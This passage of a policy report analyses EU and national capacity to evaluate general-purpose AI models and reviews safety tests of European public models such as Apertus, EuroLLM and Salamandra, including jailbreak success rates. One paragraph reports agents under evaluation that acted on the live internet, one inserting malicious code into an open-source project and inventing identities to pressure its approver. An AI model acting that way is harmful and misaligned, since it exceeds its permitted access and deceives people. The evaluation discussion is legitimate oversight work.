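5. sociotechnical risks, meaning those that arise from the way society uses a model;
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

Contractors for the first five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to work out risk scenarios and thresholds, then build tests that only the Commission can use. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train on them, even by accident, as happened with Soofi S. The contractors also fit existing public tests into the same framework, brief the Office on new developments, and run adversarial testing or uplift studies on request.

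The American non-profit FAR.AI leads the consortium for CBRN risks and will work with the Office for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise on threat scenarios, weapons and test software. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the lot on manipulation. Technopolis Group will work on sociotechnical risks with collaborators, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*.

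The tender gives the Office access to specialists it would struggle to hire, including people who are not EU citizens. But if all six contracts last three years and receive equal shares, each gets €500,000 a year, enough for perhaps three to five experts and little else. An uplift study with many participants could use up a large part of that.

The same few organisations also work for several governments. SecureBio (2026) already had a contract for biological evaluations with the US government's testing centre, and SaferAI reviewed the British institute's risk-assessment methods for about £64,000, according to the procurement notice on Find a Tender. These organisations can reuse what they learn from each government, but several governments may ask for their help at the same time, for example in the week after a major release. If the organisations overlook a danger, several governments may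 overlook it too.

### Other sources of help

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission's digital department and its cybersecurity unit. Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. ENISA could therefore help with cyber evaluations, though its experts also have to help Europe's governments and companies defend themselves against such models.

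The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which mainly studies the algorithms of large online platforms. According to the European Commission, the transparency centre is represented on the AI Board, where the member states advise on the Act. Its data scientists could help examine how a model affects people's opinions or behaviour, but they seem less suited to testing biological or cyber risks.

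The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, more people than the safety unit, and first met shortly before enforcement began. But its members have other jobs. If each gave the panel ten days a year, their combined time would equal that of fewer than three full-time employees. The panel is therefore more useful for judging difficult questions than for running long tests.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator?

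The Office could save a lot of time by relying on tests that developers commission from outside evaluators, but it first has to know whether those evaluators are competent and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026 at which the Office presented a system for scoring them on both. The Office had selected 20 organisations with experience of evaluating models, and 19 took part.

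Under the proposal, evaluators must understand the risk in question and be able to test a model for it. They must also be independent of the developer in their management, finances and operations. The participants broadly liked the idea but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria, especially on financial and management independence. For example, a company that earns most of its income from testing one developer's models has good reason not to upset that developer, even without owning shares in it.

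The Office published its report on the workshop in October and said it reflects the Office's current views, which may change. Strict rules would make the tests more trustworthy, but they could disqualify some of the few organisations able to do them. Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are in even shorter supply than staff in the safety unit.

A scoring system would also help public developers. A university consortium choosing an evaluator could see in advance whether the Office was likely to accept the results.

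### The British yardstick

The UK's AISI is the obvious comparison because it tests the same companies' models for many of the same dangers. It had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Even if two thirds of the safety unit's staff in Brussels are technical, a generous reading of Virkkunen's "majority", AISI has more than three times as many technical staff.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
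|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 145 (summer 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff focused on advanced models | About 40 | Most of the institute |
| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
| Legal power to demand access to a model | Yes | No |

The British institute has also kept a large budget. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put the budget of the British institute's American counterpart at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. That implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK.

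AISI also pays outsiders to run evaluations. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract for a fund for this work. The contract ran for about five months from October 2024, and its value is nearly as much as the EU tender provides for all six lots in an average year.

AISI has published detailed results for named models. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Published results let other researchers check the methods and let users see what a model can do. The AI Office has legal reasons to be more cautious about publishing, because its findings could become evidence in a case and could contain companies' trade secrets.

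The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Office because AISI does not enforce a law, so its staff can spend more time on research and testing. AISI also depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, whereas the AI Office can fine a company that refuses access. But the Office still needs technical staff to test the models it obtains. If it cannot test a model properly, its best evidence of the risks will be the developer's own account.

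### How many people would be enough?

Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter in September 2026. In Dagens PS, the AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that the work will probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

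These estimates are similar but not all independent, since the think tanks seem to have adopted Pour Demain's figure. Still, the British institute has 90 technical staff, so the critics' request does not seem excessive.

The Commission's response so far is the recruitment planned for 2027. If the 160 covers both the safety and compliance units, a total of 111 would be more than two thirds of that number, three years before the deadline. If it includes only people who work on models, the gap is much larger, because the compliance unit also deals with AI products and has had more of them to supervise since August 2026.

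According to Uuk, Voss was still complaining in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. More staff would solve only part of that problem if each hire takes months and each important decision has to pass through several layers of the Commission.

### What is left for a public model?

The safety unit has no duty to test a public model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and realistically it can do almost nothing for such a model beyond checking its paperwork.

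A public model above the threshold would have a stronger case for evaluation, and EUROPA's may be the first. But the unit would have to weigh it against commercial models that are more capable and have far more users. If the unit can do 11 full evaluations a year and ranks models by how much harm they could do, a public model with the abilities of Apertus would not be among the 11. A EUROPA model that performed as well as the Commission has promised might be.

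Public models are relatively cheap to evaluate. The Office can download them without negotiating access, and can run one the size of Apertus on a single server. Once the contractors have built the private tests and the software for agents, applying them to one more model should take a few people a week or two, mostly to check the results. The tests would detect unexpectedly strong abilities in biology or hacking, but would miss dangers that show up only when experts spend weeks trying to draw them out.

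Staff hired during 2027 will need several months to learn the work, so the unit may not be much stronger when EUROPA or Apertus 2 appears. An alert from the scientific panel or a serious incident could lead the Office to evaluate a public model sooner. Without either, the Office would probably run its automated tests and rely on the developer's own evaluation for the rest.

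## What can France's INESIA and other national bodies contribute?

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, has access to experts whom the AI Office would struggle to hire, especially in cybersecurity. It and its counterparts elsewhere can download an open public model and test it without permission. None of these bodies seems to have published a systemic-risk evaluation of a public model, and the AI Act does not require them to do one. Germany's institute began work only in August 2026. In Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Italy, the most likely testers either supervise AI products or help build the public model.

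### Four members, two leaders

Clara Chappaz, then France's secretary of state for AI, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025. Two parts of the government lead it, according to LNE (2025): the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE). INESIA has four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the SGDSN;
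- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing;
- PEReN, a government team of data specialists who help regulators examine online platforms.

INESIA coordinates its four members and has no legal structure of its own, so its experts remain the members' employees. France could therefore start with people who already had laboratories and, at ANSSI, security clearances. But INESIA cannot itself hire anyone or sign an access agreement with a developer, so a member has to do it on INESIA's behalf. ANSSI will also probably want its AI specialists back if a large cyberattack hits French hospitals.

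According to LNE, INESIA's three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, help make advanced models secure, and support regulators. INESIA has no enforcement powers, so its support consists of tools and advice.

### The programme for 2026 and 2027

About a year after the inauguration, INESIA published a roadmap of eleven projects, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes. Four of them support regulation. INESIA will supply evaluation tools to the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the AI Act, and the DGE will brief the members on the Act every quarter. ANSSI and PEReN will build an open-source library for testing software that detects AI-generated text, images and sound. VIGINUM, the state service that monitors foreign interference online, will help.

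The fourth project, SEPIA, which ANSSI has led since 2025, covers the security of products that contain AI. Its staff are cataloguing known attacks and defences, and will develop penetration tests in which outside auditors try to break into a product. This work would help check whether a provider protects its model properly, which Article 55 of the AI Act requires for models above the systemic-risk threshold. Checking whether a model could help someone attack a hospital requires different tests.

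Three more projects deal with systemic risk. The members want to identify the most useful research, assess ways of reducing the risks and assemble test data, first for models and then for AI agents. They also want to strengthen France's position in the international network of AI safety institutes. The rest of the programme includes open competitions on particular evaluation tasks and shared software and hardware for running tests.

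INESIA's published roadmap gives no dates for the most important results, as LeMagIT points out. LeMagIT sees the systemic-risk work as a counterweight to the developers, because the public generally has to rely on their claims about cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. This slightly overstates the public's dependence on developers, since the British AISI tests for some of these dangers and publishes results. But a French authority would need its own tests to check those results.

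Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, made a similar point at a press conference reported in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*. He wants French researchers to have their own criteria and private test benches, partly because these would give developers a reason to talk to the researchers. INESIA, however, plans to look for many of its components among open-source tools. Such tools are cheaper and easier for others to check, but developers can train their models on public tests.

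Sportisse also warned that evaluation will remain unrealistic if developers refuse to share information such as a model's parameters. The public models largely avoid this problem because their parameters are already online. They would be good models for a new institute to practise on, even if nobody expects them to be very dangerous.

### What LNE's 1,500 evaluations measured

LNE reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in over 15 years, covering language processing, image processing and robotics. That averages about 100 a year, compared with the 11 or so full systemic-risk evaluations we roughly estimated earlier that the AI Office's safety unit could manage. LNE's figure must therefore include many much smaller tests, and many of its evaluations must predate modern chatbots.

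Testing speech recognition software is a good example of what a measurement laboratory does. Testers play recordings to the software, compare its output with a transcript that people have checked, and count the wrong words. The right answer is known in advance, so another laboratory can repeat the test and should get nearly the same result.

A systemic-risk evaluation rarely has such an answer key. Testers have to judge how much help from a model would be dangerous, and a model that fails on the first attempt may succeed with better instructions.

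LNE's experience is still useful for part of this work, because its staff know how to keep test data secret, treat competing products alike and work out how much a score could vary by chance. Many AI benchmarks are weak on these points. INESIA would need other specialists to test models on weapons and hacking, and ANSSI can supply only the hacking specialists.

### Staff and money

ANSSI had 696 staff and VIGINUM had 56, according to the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*. Most of ANSSI's staff protect government networks and respond to attacks, work that does not involve testing language models. It is not publicly clear how many people the four members assign to INESIA. If ANSSI lent 2 percent of its staff, INESIA would have 14 cybersecurity experts, about a third as many people as the AI Office's safety unit.

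INESIA's budget is equally hard to determine. LNE mentions support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. France 2030 also funds a €13.5 million research programme at Inria on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, described in LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is 50% more than the AI Office's €9 million tender, but it pays for research, and regulators may not be able to use the results for some time.

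Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no article on AI in the 2027 budget bill and could not clearly trace the €655 million that the prime minister had promised in June. Boero mentions a new French AI authority called ARIANE. If ARIANE also takes on evaluation, the government will have to decide what INESIA should still do.

French auditors and senators have criticised the institutions and budgets around INESIA, though not INESIA itself. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office, found that the first phase of the national AI strategy, which began in 2018, involved many bodies with complex interactions, and that the government tracked about €1.3 billion in spending incompletely. An institute with four members and two leaders could easily repeat these problems, especially without its own budget. The French Sénat found that the 2025 allocation for the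 part of the budget that includes the SGDSN was too small and had to be increased during the year.

### Has INESIA tested a public model?

INESIA is not known to have evaluated Apertus, ALIA, EuroLLM or France's Luciole. The closest case is probably the international network's joint multilingual test of 2025, which France took part in and which included a model from Mistral, a private French company. Unpublished tests may exist, particularly at ANSSI, which has good reason to keep some findings secret.

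INESIA has no formal role in the AI Act, but the AI Office could appoint INESIA's experts to carry out an evaluation under Article 92, or borrow them as temporary staff. Article 84, as passed in 2024, also provides for "Union AI testing support structures", which give independent technical advice to the Commission and national authorities. LNE would be an obvious candidate for this role.

So far, the connection is mainly political. In a declaration on 17 July 2026, the French and German governments agreed that their evaluation institutes would work together and strengthen the AI Office's expertise. The declaration includes no projects or funding, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA*.

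### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety and security institute on 8 June 2026, and the government announced its launch on 31 August. Much like INESIA, AISI Deutschland has begun as a virtual institute that draws on existing authorities. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its mandate as purely scientific and technical. The government wants it to complement the AI Office, and the two were already in contact in early August.

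Two authorities provide the German institute's first staff. The cybersecurity authority, BSI, deals with attacks and misuse, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, deals with unintended errors. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives a medical AI that overlooks a tumour as an example of such an error. The division is less clear for an agent that breaks out of its test environment and into a company's computers, because that is both an error and an attack.

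Some interest groups want the permanent institute to be clearly separate from both authorities, because developers may be more open with people who do not regulate them. The separation matters more for AI products than for general-purpose models, since only the Commission can take action over a model. Pralle and colleagues discuss a limited company owned by the federal government, which could set pay more freely. The industry association Bitkom also wants salaries outside the public pay scales, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

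German authorities have had little access to the most capable models. In May 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner told members of parliament that neither EU nor national authorities had tested Anthropic's Mythos and that her agency had to rely on its British and American counterparts. Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"* relays this from Politico, which spoke to three people at the closed meeting. By late October, BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had still not tested the model itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. The €250 million in that article's headline is the ceiling for an AI platform services contract, not the institute's budget.

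Other German public bodies evaluate models for everyday use. The Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints passports, compares more than 50 language models for public administration in its MÖVE project, as it announced in *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online*. An office choosing a model to summarise letters needs this kind of comparison, but the comparison cannot replace a test of whether the model could help build a weapon.

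### Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Italy

Spain has had a dedicated AI supervisor, AESIA, since before the AI Act took effect. AESIA mainly supervises products, and much of its early work was guidance for companies. It is part of the digital ministry, under the same state secretariat that oversees ALIA's funding and policy. If AESIA tested ALIA and found a serious problem, it would have to report it to the secretariat responsible for the project.

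Poland has a similar difficulty. The research institute NASK has relevant experts, but it helps develop PLLuM, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs both supervises NASK and acts as PLLuM's provider. The government has proposed a new commission to supervise AI. This commission could be more independent if it gets technical staff.

In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO develops GPT-NL with two partners, so the data protection authority would be a more independent tester. Before the general election of October 2025, the authority compared four chatbots with established voting-advice tools and found that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. The study tested finished products, but it shows that a national authority can produce useful evidence on influence over voters without privileged access to a model.

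Italy has divided its AI supervision between its digital agency, AgID, and its cybersecurity agency, ACN. Sapienza University in Rome has built Minerva, a family of small public models that pose little systemic risk. EUROPA's much larger model is a better reason for Italy to build testing skills, because the consortium's leader, Domyn, is Italian.

In the table, "not known" means that no reliable public information is available, so a body marked this way may still have technical staff or have tested a model.

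| Country | Public model | Body that could test it | Technical staff | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Luciole | INESIA's members | Not known for INESIA; ANSSI had 696 staff of all kinds | Over 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by LNE; none known of a public language model |
| Germany | Soofi S | AISI Deutschland | Not known | Over 50 language models compared by the Bundesdruckerei for office use |
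| Spain | ALIA | AESIA | Not known | Not known |
| Poland | PLLuM | NASK, which also helps to develop it | Not known | Not known |
| Netherlands | GPT-NL | Data protection authority | Not known | Four chatbots as voting aids |
| Italy | Minerva | ACN | Not known | Not known |

### Should the experts work for Brussels?

The best argument for pooling is that Europe has few people who can do this work, and only the AI Office has the authority to act on their findings about a model. If each of the six countries lent the Office five testers who spent half their time on evaluations, the testers could complete about 14 full evaluations a year. This estimate uses the same rough method that gave 11 for the safety unit. National governments would keep paying the testers, and the Office would avoid its slow recruitment process.

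Safe test environments are another reason to share. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the British AISI was evaluating them in July 2026. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. AISI had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. If an institute with about 250 employees can make this mistake, six small ones working separately probably will too.

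Wählisch worries about national research that leads to no action, though he does not call for a single European institute. He wants Germany to decide in advance who can demand corrective action when its institute finds a serious threat, and when to involve the AI Office. Plattner has also called for binding rules and a body that checks whether AI companies follow them, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. The AI Office already has that job for general-purpose models, but too few staff to do it thoroughly.

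Supporters of national capacity put more weight on security. Bitkom wants the German institute to follow the British model and concentrate on threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, argued in April 2026 that Europe should build its own AI-based cyber defences to avoid depending on companies such as Anthropic. An agency like ANSSI also has information about attackers that it may not be allowed to share with EU institutions, and a government facing an attack will not want to wait for the Commission to set its priorities.

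National bodies may also look at risks that the EU misses. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want Germany's institute to examine privacy and the use of AI in jobs, healthcare and policing as well. This would bring its work closer to the problems people have when a town hall uses a public model, but it would spread a small staff very thinly. Bitkom's narrower mandate seems more realistic for the first few years.

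France and Germany are trying to do both, with separate institutes that cooperate and support the AI Office. This is probably the right arrangement for frontier models, provided that the institutes share test software and agree on who tests what. For public models, the larger problem is independence, because the national tester often answers to the ministry that pays for the model or works alongside its developers. Inria, for example, has released French-English language models. Since anyone can download the public models, countries could test each other's. AISI Deutschland could test ALIA, and INESIA could test PLLuM. The Franco-German agreement would be a natural place to start, with French experts testing Soofi S and German experts testing Luciole.

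## What safety tests have the public developers run themselves?

Public developers have mostly tested whether their chatbots refuse harmful requests, produce insulting text or rely on stereotypes. The Apertus team seems to have gone furthest, with a small manual test of whether its first model could help someone make a weapon. The main report on EuroLLM-22B contains no safety results, and TildeOpen's developers say they have not run a formal safety evaluation. No developer is known to have tested for loss of control. No published test comes close to what the AI Act would require of models above the systemic-risk threshold.

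### Base models and fine-tuned models

A base model has not yet been trained to refuse requests, so testing its refusals would show little. Developers add this training later, often in a last stage of fine-tuning called alignment, which trains the model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Tests of dangerous knowledge are useful for both base and fine-tuned models, because a base model may give information that its fine-tuned version withholds.

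TildeOpen and OpenEuroLLM's Prelude are base models, while Apertus, EuroLLM and ALIA have both base and instruction-tuned versions. The model card for the base *ALIA-40b* warns that its output may be "inappropriate, misleading, biased, or unsafe" and strongly recommends further training before anyone uses it in a real product.

Refusals give less protection when developers also publish a model's base version, because a malicious user can download that version and fine-tune it into a model that doesn't refuse.

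### The benchmarks for Apertus

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran five safety benchmarks on the fine-tuned versions of the first Apertus. They also ran four of the benchmarks on other developers' models, 20 models in all. Their results therefore include outside tests of several European public models, although the testers build a competing model.

HarmBench contains harmful requests in eight categories, including biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. Testers make some requests plainly and wrap others in jailbreaks, which are prompts people have written to trick a model into answering. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

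BBQ uses questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. ToxiGen, in the version used here, measures how well a model recognises veiled insults. Half of its examples are harmless, so guessing scores about 50 percent. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the start of a text and checks whether the continuation is toxic. The Apertus team used only a tenth of the prompts and a different grading program, so its RealToxicityPrompts figures are not comparable with those in other papers.

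| Fine-tuned model | HarmBench, overall (lower is better) | Plain requests (lower is better) | Jailbreaks (lower is better) | BBQ (higher is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | Toxic continuations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B, first version | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 0.2 |
| Apertus-8B, first version | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 80.2 | 0.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B, preview | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 | 0.2 |
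| EuroLLM-9B | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 65.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| Salamandra-7B (Spain) | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 4.2 |
| Minerva-7B (Italy) | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 1.3 |
| Teuken-7B (Germany) | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 78.4 | 85.9 | 0.1 |

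EuroLLM refused far more harmful requests than Apertus. The testers had no obvious reason to favour EuroLLM, which makes this result more credible. EuroLLM may have learned to refuse from its training answers, many of which were generated by other companies' models.

The gap is much smaller for plain requests. Apertus-70B complied with about 10 percent of them, slightly fewer than Qwen3-32B and well under half as many as Google's and Meta's models. Jailbreaks count five times as much as plain requests in the overall HarmBench scores, so the scores mainly measure how easily people can trick a model. The Apertus team chose not to make its model resist jailbreaks.

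Teuken complied with plain harmful requests more often than with jailbreaks. It probably refused few plain requests to begin with, so jailbreaks had little to overcome, and the longer jailbreak prompts may just have been harder for it to follow.

The team does not break down its HarmBench scores by category. The benchmark's eight categories include copyright, so readers cannot tell from the table whether Apertus answered requests about nerve agents or requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

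The fifth benchmark, LinguaSafe, covers twelve languages and weights harmful answers by severity. In English, Apertus-70B scored 39 for crime and 58 for fairness (lower is better). The LinguaSafe paper reports averages of 21 to 45 percent for open-weight models, but these were calculated somewhat differently.

### Testing Apertus by hand

The Apertus team also questioned both sizes of its model by hand about five risks. For each risk, the team described who might misuse the model or come to harm and which legitimate uses it wanted to preserve.

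The weapons test covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that someone might make at home. The team tested a jailbroken version of the model, reasoning that the only lasting protection is an open model that lacks the knowledge needed to make such weapons.

The testers first asked Apertus for instructions. It returned fragments that named worrying ingredients and might convince a layperson, but none was complete or specific enough to be more useful than sources that are quick to find. The testers then gave it instructions that experts recognise as dangerous and asked what would happen. Apertus did not identify any of them as describing a potential weapon and gave only general safety warnings. The team judged the risk "sufficiently mitigated".

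This is the most relevant published test of a public model for systemic risk, because the testers jailbroke the model and examined its answers as well as its refusals. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report how many questions the testers asked, how long they spent or how they jailbroke the model. Making a homemade chemical weapon is also a different problem from making a pathogen, which may require weeks of laboratory work.

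The other four tests were similar:

- **Military tactics.** Apertus knew a fair amount about military matters but gave no sufficiently detailed or useful tactics.
- **Disinformation in small languages.** Detection software consistently recognised the model's texts as machine-written, and in the smallest languages they contained enough mistakes for people to notice.
- **Medical misinformation.** The model usually refused to confirm false claims, but did worse in smaller languages. The team decided that this needed more systematic testing but should not delay the release.
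- **Private individuals.** Apertus consistently declined to give information about private people, with some lapses when a name resembled that of a public figure.

Some of the questions came from recent problems with other chatbots. One asks whether sodium bromide is a good replacement for table salt. Sodium bromide is poisonous when used that way, so a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone who trusted the model.

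The disinformation result is less reassuring than it looks because most people who see a false story on social media will not run it through detection software. The test also did not measure whether the model's texts changed anyone's mind, which is the central question for harmful manipulation.

The team lists only resistance to jailbreaks as out of scope. It argues that whoever deploys the model should add protective filters, and that very strict safety training would make the model less useful. It found nothing to justify delaying the release, and it opened a public page for reporting harmful answers.

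### A test written from the Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus team also used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to write a safety test. It gave Qwen the section on preventing harm from the Swiss AI Charter, a list of principles for how Apertus should behave. Qwen derived nine kinds of harmful behaviour from it, then wrote three scenarios for each kind and three prompts for each scenario, 81 prompts in all. A language model was then to decide whether the harm had occurred in each of Apertus's answers.

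The nine kinds include enabling discrimination, failing to help someone in a crisis, giving dangerous instructions and undermining disaster relief. Most concern everyday chatbot use. In one prompt, a woman with leadership skills asks for career advice, and the judge checks whether the answer steers her towards a stereotypically female job.

The appendix on the test contains the prompts but no scores. The team describes most of the appendix as a machine-generated log and does not vouch for the scenarios or claim they are complete. The team also points out that the test contains no legitimate requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. A model that refused everything could therefore do very well.

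### What is known about Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 has new abilities, such as reasoning and better tool use, that could make it more useful to criminals as well as to ministries, so the first version's safety test results may not apply to it.

The model card swiss-ai published at release lists the safety benchmarks but not the scores, which swiss-ai promised in a technical report "in the coming weeks". These benchmarks are more relevant to systemic risk than those in the first list. They include WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack; MultiJail, which contains harmful requests in several languages; and RealGuardrails, which tests whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them.

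None of the image benchmarks on the card seems to test harmful requests, even though a user could put one into a picture. The tool-use benchmark measures whether the model calls tools correctly, not what damage it could do with them. According to the card, Apertus 1.5 cannot use tools in reasoning mode. This makes it less suitable for long autonomous tasks such as a cyberattack, at least until somebody modifies it.

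### Salamandra and ALIA

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) has a full chapter on the safety of BSC's smaller Salamandra models. It covers bias and safety in English, Spanish and Catalan, on the grounds that safety training in one language often works poorly in another. The team translated BBQ into Spanish and adapted it to stereotypes common in Spain.

Its scoring method measures bias as well as accuracy. Some BBQ questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for these is the number of answers that follow the stereotype minus the number that contradict it, divided by the number of questions. For example, if a model answers 100 such questions with 70 "unknowns", 20 answers that follow the stereotype and 10 that contradict it, its accuracy is 70 percent and its bias score is (20 − 10) / 100, or 0.1. A model with 15 mistakes in each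 direction would have the same accuracy but a bias score of zero.

Other questions contain enough information for a clear answer. For these, the team takes the model's accuracy when the facts confirm the stereotype and subtracts its accuracy when they contradict it. The difference shows whether a prejudice can override what the text states.

The team also attacked its own models and reports success rates of up to 86 percent for two types of attack. In the Apertus team's tests, jailbreaks worked on Salamandra-7B only about 15 percent of the time. Both figures could be correct, since the attacks differed and the model sizes may have differed too, but a success rate means little without a description of the attack.

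According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, BSC trained the current ALIA-40b in three further stages after the base model, the last for human preferences and safety. BSC warns that the model may still "occasionally" produce unwanted output. It is not clear how often this happens or whether BSC tested the model for any of the systemic risks. The Salamandra results don't show either, because ALIA-40b is larger and was fine-tuned differently.

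### EuroLLM, TildeOpen and OpenEuroLLM

The main text of *EuroLLM-22B* has no safety section and reports no safety benchmark.

The Apertus team got its good results for EuroLLM-22B by testing an earlier preview version. EuroLLM's developers have since used a new fine-tuning recipe to raise the model's instruction-following score from 61.6 to 67.2. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better unless its training includes enough refusals. Repeating HarmBench on the current version would show whether this has happened.

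Tilde openly acknowledges that "no formal safety or bias evaluation has yet been performed" on TildeOpen, which Bergmanis and colleagues call an important gap. They explain that most tests exist only in English and reflect American culture. This is a good reason not to rely on a translated bias test, but it doesn't apply to tests of weapons knowledge, because chemistry does not vary by culture. Tilde could have run those tests in English, which TildeOpen supports.

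Before training, Tilde tried to reduce the risk that its model would repeat pro-Russian propaganda. It cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently in the hope that AI developers would train on them. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated false stories from the network. Tilde blocked known propaganda sites in all languages. It also sorted the remaining Russian texts by topic and removed those about subjects such as geopolitics and war, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

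This may well have helped, but Tilde has not measured the effect and warns that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. An obvious next step would be to fine-tune TildeOpen as a chatbot and ask it the audit's questions.

OpenEuroLLM warned users that Prelude never refuses a request. It is not clear whether the consortium has tested what the model knows about weapons or cyberattacks.

### Tests for copied text

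The Apertus and TildeOpen teams both tested whether their models repeat training texts word for word, which matters for copyright and can matter for privacy.

The Apertus team trained its model with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the learning process so that the model cannot memorise a whole passage. To test this, the team put passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. The model's continuations of these passages were no closer to the originals than its continuations of passages it had never seen. It reproduced only 22 of 10,672 passages nearly verbatim, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible.

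The exceptions reveal a weakness in how the method chooses which tokens to leave out. It bases the choice on the 50 tokens before them, so even a different line break changes it. Famous texts appear online in many versions, so a token left out of one copy can be included in another, and the model eventually learns the whole passage.

Tilde gave its model the first halves of 965 training documents. In 51 cases, mostly translations or program code, the continuation closely resembled the original. One was an Estonian medical text that appeared at least five times in the data, although Tilde had limited each document to two and a half repetitions. The limit apparently did not catch copies from different sources.

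### The five systemic risks

The table shows what developers are known to have tested in their own models. "Partly tested" means they tried some relevant questions or attacks. "Tested" would require a defined scenario, a threshold for danger and a model that does not refuse requests, and none of the models has been tested to that standard. "Not known" means the available information does not show whether the developers ran tests. The table leaves out the tests for copied text.

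| Model | Weapons (CBRN) | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | Partly tested | Not reported | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Apertus 1.5 | Test named, no score | Not reported | Test named, no score | Not reported | Test named, no score |
| EuroLLM-22B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
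| Salamandra | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Partly tested |
| ALIA-40b, fine-tuned | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| TildeOpen | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prelude 9B | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

"Partly tested" is a generous label for cyber offence. For the first Apertus, the label is based only on the cybercrime questions in HarmBench, which test whether a model agrees to help with an attack but not whether it could break into a computer.

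The lack of tests for loss of control is easier to defend. Such tests check whether a model deceives its operators or works around restrictions during long tasks, and today's public models are poor at long tasks of any kind. The risk could start to matter with Apertus 2 or EUROPA's model, since both teams will probably want their models to work as agents.

### What the Code of Practice would add

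A developer whose model crossed the systemic-risk threshold could follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which calls for much more than benchmark scores.

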